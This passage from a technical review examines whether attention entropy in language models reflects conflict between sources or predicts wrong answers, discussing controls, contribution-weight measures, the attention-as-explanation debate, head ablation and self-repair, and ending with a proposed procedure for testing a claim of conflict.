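The predictor did better with real entropies than with shuffled ones, but it did best with no entropies at all. A researcher who used only the shuffled control would have concluded that entropy helps to predict errors. Real entropies can beat shuffled ones simply because they are related to the confidence, and so repeat information the predictor already has. Shuffling destroys that relation along with any other information in the entropies.

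The second row does not prove that entropy adds nothing, because the predictors can miss part of a real effect. The researchers tested this by generating artificial labels for right and wrong answers in which entropy mattered by a known amount, then measuring how much of that effect the predictors found. When the planted effect was 0.010 nats, the predictors recovered between 24% and 59% of it, depending on the model design and dataset.

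An effect of this size is not trivial. Suppose that 80% of a set of equally confident predictions are right. If the half with lower entropy is right 86% of the time and the half with higher entropy 74% of the time, entropy provides about 0.011 nats of information about whether a prediction is right. In the worst case, the predictor would miss about three-quarters of such an effect.

The reason is that extra inputs make a predictor harder to train. Let $L_c$ and $L_{c,R}$ be the losses of the predictors without and with entropy, and let $e_c$ and $e_{c,R}$ be the amounts by which each falls short of the best possible predictor with the same inputs. Then

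$$L_c - L_{c,R} = I(T; R \mid c) + e_c - e_{c,R}$$

where $I(T; R \mid c)$ is the information that entropy really adds. If entropy is worth 0.005 nats but the extra inputs cost 0.006 in accuracy of fit, the predictor with entropy looks worse by 0.001. Something close to this happened in the simulations. For one design and dataset, a planted effect of 0.005 nats appeared as a loss of about 0.0005. The loss of 0.00128 on the real labels is therefore compatible with entropy adding nothing, but also with a real effect that the predictor was too weak to use.

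The researchers also tested whether entropy adds predictive information to the classifier's full set of output scores, which contain more information than its top probability alone. The predictor with entropy did slightly worse on average, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the comparison is unresolved. They trained the classifiers with an extra objective that improves the match between confidence and accuracy, so models trained without it might behave differently.

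None of the token-attention studies described above reports this kind of comparison. For HeadEntropy, it would involve predicting correctness from the model's confidence and the response length, then adding each head's entropy and testing whether predictions improve on new questions. Adding a planted effect to the data would show how well the test can detect an improvement, and therefore how to interpret a failure to find one.

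### Wrong answers and conflict

Even a strong link between diffuse attention and wrong answers would not show that conflict causes either. None of these studies of attention entropy records whether the sources in a prompt contradict each other, so they can't distinguish conflict between two answers from a lack of information about the answer.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 questions illustrates how much the two can differ. The example assumes, in line with the persuasion experiments described earlier, that attention is concentrated once the model has accepted a persuasive wrong argument.

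| Kind of question | Questions | Correct answers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 600 | 600 | Concentrated |
| The model does not know and guesses among four options | 300 | 75 | Diffuse |
| A persuasive argument for a wrong answer has won | 100 | 0 | Concentrated |

Attention entropy has an AUROC of 0.79 here (counting ties as half), which is higher than HeadEntropy's average. Of the 325 wrong answers, it flags all 225 that don't come from a conflict and none of the 100 that do, so the high AUROC is not evidence that entropy detects conflict.

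A model can also answer correctly despite a conflict. Under harm pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku still chose the right letter on nearly half the questions. If attention was also diffuse on those questions, a method that treats diffuse attention as a sign of error would flag these correct answers as errors, even though a conflict was present.

To test whether attention entropy responds specifically to conflict, researchers could compare wrong answers matched for confidence, prompt length and response length. Half would come from prompts with two contradictory passages, and half from prompts whose passages leave the question open. If entropy is equally high in both groups, it reflects the model's uncertainty, whatever its cause.

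## From attention weights to causes of a decision

Even if attention entropy rises with conflict and not just with uncertainty, the spread of a head's attention may have no effect on the answer. Rana warns that attention weights are "a routing signal, not a direct indicator of information use". A head's influence also depends on what it copies from each token and on what other heads and later layers do.

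### Equal weights, different values

A head that puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two tokens has an attention entropy of 0.693 nats, whatever the tokens' value vectors are. In the table, the first entry of each value vector counts towards the answer "Monday" and the second towards "Tuesday".

| Values of the two tokens | Output at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Output at weights (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical: (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
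| Opposed: (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| One near zero: (2, 0) and (0.02, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (1.802, 0) |

If a head splits its attention between two tokens with identical values, the split doesn't affect the head's output. If the values are equal and opposite, an even split cancels them, and the head adds nothing to the running vector. If one value is near zero, the other token supplies nearly all of the output, even when each token gets half the attention.

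For two tokens with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output is

$$o = v_2 + a_1\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

so moving weight from one token to the other matters only as far as their values differ. Two sources can tie exactly for a head's attention without any consequence for the answer.

### Measuring what a head copies

One remedy is to weight attention by the size of what the head copies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pass each value through the head's output matrix to get a transformed value $\tilde v_j$, then measure the length of $a_j \tilde v_j$. Dividing each length by the total gives shares whose entropy can be computed. With equal attention weights, this entropy is still 0.693 nats when the values are identical or opposed, but only 0.056 nats when one value is near zero.

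Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The separator token that marks the end of each paragraph received large attention weights but contributed little, because its transformed value vectors were short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06), and lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. Weighting by length therefore matters most for special tokens and sinks, and would usually make less difference when two ordinary words have similar attention weights.

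Length does not show whether two contributions reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how much of the output $o$ each token accounts for:

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot a_j \tilde v_j}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = a_j\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}\,\cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

These contributions sum to 1, but some can be negative, so they have no Shannon entropy. With the opposed values above and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the contributions are 3 and −2. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, they are 25.5 and −24.5, and at an exact tie they are undefined because the output is zero. For a single head, the measure is therefore least stable when two opposed sources balance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that uses the combined output of all heads in a layer, which is less likely to be zero.

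They tested this version on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each of several measures, set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Contribution weights were best at identifying both the tokens that mattered and those that did not, while raw attention weights were worst. The ranking averages each token's contribution over all later positions, so the test provides little evidence about which token determined a particular answer.

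The study also suggests that sinks are not merely idle. The first token's transformed value tends to point against those of the other tokens, so attending to it can cancel part of what a head would otherwise copy. Dropping the sink before computing entropy hides this effect.

Even signed contributions do not reveal that two sources support incompatible answers. If one token has the value (2, 0), for Monday, and the other (0, 2), for Tuesday, an even split gives (1, 1). Each token contributes 0.5, as if they were cooperating. To see the opposition, one has to measure each contribution along the difference between the two answers:

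$$D_j = a_j\,\tilde v_j \cdot (w_{\text{Monday}} - w_{\text{Tuesday}})$$

Here $w$ is the direction the model uses to score each answer as an output. In this example, $D_j$ is +1 for one token and −1 for the other. The measure resembles Zeng's contributions, described earlier, but compares two answers instead of scoring one. Kamath and colleagues use a similar product inside the model, called "head loadings", which multiplies a head's attention weight by how strongly the head converts a feature at the position it reads from into a particular feature at the position it writes to.

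The length of a head's whole output is simpler to compute. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages this length over the tokens of a text, then sets the head's output to zero to check its causal contribution. At even weights, the lengths in the table above are 2, 0 and 1.01, so this measure reflects the cancellation. But an output can also be short because the head reads only short values.

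All these measures assume that a position holds the content of its own token. Luger and colleagues found an exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while studying a head that they had already found tends to attend between places that do not belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Adding up the attention on each passage of a prompt can therefore miss information that earlier heads have moved elsewhere.

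### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks carry information from word to word as they process a text. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and identifying diabetes from hospital notes.

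Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets for a recurrent network, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information between words before attention acts, so the weight on a word such as "waste" partly reflects the words around it. They also caution that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance.

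Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. Separately, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006. However, changing the weights changed the prediction considerably for medical notes that showed diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

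Shuffling attention weights doesn't change their entropy, so Jain and Wallace's experiment also shows that attention patterns with the same entropy can give nearly identical predictions on one text and very different predictions on another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusions drawn from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 weights to keep a single prediction fixed, but this does not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

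Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four checks. In one, they replaced the learned weights with even ones to see whether a task needs attention. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, hardly fell on business and world news (from 0.964 to 0.960), but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. In another, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies from the starting point alone.

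For a third check, they trained a complete model to match the original's predictions with different attention weights, and found that this was possible. On long film reviews, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.405 nats out of a possible 0.693.

In the remaining check, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights would be useful to another model. They gave fixed weights from different sources to a simple network that processes each word on its own. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

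| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights helped much less, except on the anaemia task.

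The main results on both sides of the debate hold, in that training can produce attention weights that identify useful words, but a very different pattern of weights can support the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches how the model reached its prediction. A claim of routing conflict requires a faithful explanation because it is about what pushed the model towards each source.

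*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) took a more causal approach. It set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. The paper describes the results as tentatively positive for attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision.

These experiments predate most work on large language models, and their figures for networks with one attention layer do not apply to transformers. Transformers still have the problem of mixed information, because every layer moves content between positions, as in the Zambia example.

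### Removing heads that seem to work together

Researchers can test a head directly by ablation, which means removing its output. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used ablation to test whether heads whose attention is concentrated when they process the same texts also work together. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position, which Xu considers nearly interchangeable with entropy for most heads. Xu then grouped heads whose weights tended to be high on the same texts, set the outputs of one group to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

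Four groups from Pythia and OLMo, two models with about a billion parameters, passed this test. Removing ten heads from OLMo cut its next-token accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random groups slightly lowered its loss.

Removing a group of 22 heads from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, gave no evidence that the heads share a useful function. The group had looked promising because the grouping matched known types of heads better than groupings from ten random divisions of the texts. But removing the heads lowered the model's loss by 0.65 nats on the texts used to find the group and by 1.25 nats on the others, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random groups. Xu interprets the heads' contribution as mostly noise. The model's predictions were poor to begin with, so removal may instead have made wrong predictions less confident. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage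 points on either set of texts.

The four passes are weaker evidence than some of the paper's statistics suggest. On ordinary text, the selected heads in OLMo did damage more than 36 standard deviations beyond that of the random groups. But the selected heads were all in the first two layers, while Xu's protocol draws the random heads from the whole model. On artificial text, where both came from the same layers, the difference in loss was only about two standard deviations. Part of the larger gap is probably due to the heads' early position, as with the high-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B. Also, with only five random groups, a selected group no different from the others would still do the most damage in one test out of six.

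The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the outcome chosen. In Pythia, removing nine heads lowered the correct token's output score by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. Xu concludes that later layers partly rebuild what the heads had supplied. However, the loss is the log-sum-exp of all the scores minus the correct token's score, so the log-sum-exp must have fallen by 2.95 on average. The competing scores fell almost as much as the correct one, which could happen if ablation shifted all the scores down together. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is clearer evidence of damage.

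Xu also found attention patterns without a measurable function. After Pythia had trained on a billion tokens, the heads that would later specialise in the previous token already gave it 74 times as much attention as a random position, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo, removing the heads that would later specialise in the first token reduced accuracy even before they had begun to favour that token. But setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant that it adds to every text, which later layers may have come to rely on. Replacing the output with its average would test this explanation.

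Comparisons of whole layers need similar care. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning changes attention in each layer and how causally important each layer is, then uses entropy to summarise how widely each quantity is spread across the layers. The two entropies could be equal even if attention changes mostly in early layers and the causally important layers come late. Checking whether attention changes most in the causally important layers requires the layer-by-layer values.

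### Redundant heads and later layers

When removing a head has no effect, another head may have taken over. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work by Michel and colleagues, who removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little while removing both does serious damage. For example, removing each head alone might lower the correct answer's score by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 3, far more than the 0.2 obtained by adding the separate effects.

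Some compensation appears only after part of a model is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer, another changes its contribution to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to compensate.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head's output is replaced. It compares the amount the head adds directly to the correct token's score with how far that score falls when the researchers swap in the head's output from another text. If the head adds 2 but the score falls by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up 1.2. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, though it was usually incomplete. Some of these heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B,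 where no attention or feed-forward block follows. Part of the repair there probably comes from the final rescaling of the running vector, because the amount of rescaling also changes when the head's output is replaced.

Later layers can also counteract a head that is working normally. According to *The Hydra Effect*, late feed-forward blocks tend to make the most likely token less likely. Suppose these blocks halve any lead "Monday" has over "Tuesday". If a head raises the lead from 4 to 6, the final lead rises from 2 to 3, so removing the head lowers the final lead by only 1.

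In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads to stop the model from retrieving "Sally", but they reversed the answer in the banana example by scaling up the output of one head. Amplifying a head may therefore change a decision even when removing that head would not.

### A procedure for testing a claim of conflict

Researchers have no established standard for testing whether diffuse attention comes from a routing conflict. The following procedure combines the controls discussed so far. It uses the example of a question about the day of a meeting, which one passage gives as Monday and another as Tuesday.

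The conflicting prompt should be compared with several control prompts of equal length. In one, both passages give Monday, and in others, a neutral passage replaces one of them. Every version should use the same format and be tested with the passages in both orders and in several wordings. Matching length and format rules out attention spreading over extra tokens and unfamiliar structure as causes of higher entropy. The control in which both passages agree tests whether entropy rises whenever a head has two good matches. If entropy is as high with two Mondays as with Monday and Tuesday, it can't be used to distinguish contradiction from agreement.

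Researchers should choose the heads on a separate set of questions before computing any entropies. A good criterion is whether restoring a head's attention weights, without altering its values, changes which passage the model follows. They should also fix the layers, the reading position and the entropy formula in advance. In a model with 1,000 heads, about 50 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so entropy differences are weak evidence if the heads were selected for having them. Comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers rules out an effect that any heads at that depth would show.

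For every question, the report should list the following beside each head's entropy:

- the attention weight on each passage, on sinks and on everything else;
- each passage's contribution to the difference between the scores of "Monday" and "Tuesday";
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the chosen heads.

We can use the attention weights to rule out cases where entropy rises because of irrelevant tokens or because an idle head becomes active. The contributions help us rule out a split between tokens whose values support the same answer, and the divergence between heads shows when they each attend to a different passage. Earlier heads can move a passage's content to other positions, so it is useful to check the weights on each passage by masking one passage at a time.

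The decisive step is to remove one of the competing demands. Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" tie for the most attention from a chosen head, as in the earlier ten-token example. If the researchers lower the score of "Tuesday" from 4 to 0 and leave all the value vectors unchanged, entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.72 nats. Entropy would fall by the same amount in every case below, so only the model's answer distinguishes them.

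| What the two high-scoring tokens are | Expected change in the answer when one loses its match |
|---|---|
| Contradictory sources, and the head affects the answer | Moves towards the remaining source |
| Two statements of the same fact | Little or none |
| Two numbers that the model has to add | Becomes wrong or less certain |
| Contradictory sources, but other heads compensate | Little or none until the other heads' attention is frozen |

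Removing "Monday" instead should move the answer the other way. If only one removal matters, the evidence supports an influential source but not a conflict between two. Changing the scores by the same amount in random directions rules out general disruption. Running the test once with the other heads' attention frozen and once with it free to change shows how much those heads compensate. Testing the chosen heads one at a time can miss redundancy, so researchers should also remove them together.

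When an intervention both lowers a head's entropy and changes which source the head favours, either change could have caused a new answer. Two further interventions can separate these effects. Swapping a head's weights on the two passages, say from (0.7, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.7), changes the favoured source but leaves entropy the same. Doubling all the scores in the tied head preserves the tie but lowers entropy from 1.04 to 0.71 nats. If the swap changes the answer and the doubling does not, the balance between sources matters more than entropy.

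The last comparison tests whether entropy adds information beyond the model's own confidence in its answer. Among prompts for which the model gives its answer the same probability, entropy should still help distinguish contradictory passages from passages that leave the question open. The evaluation needs the same safeguards as the confidence-only comparison described earlier.
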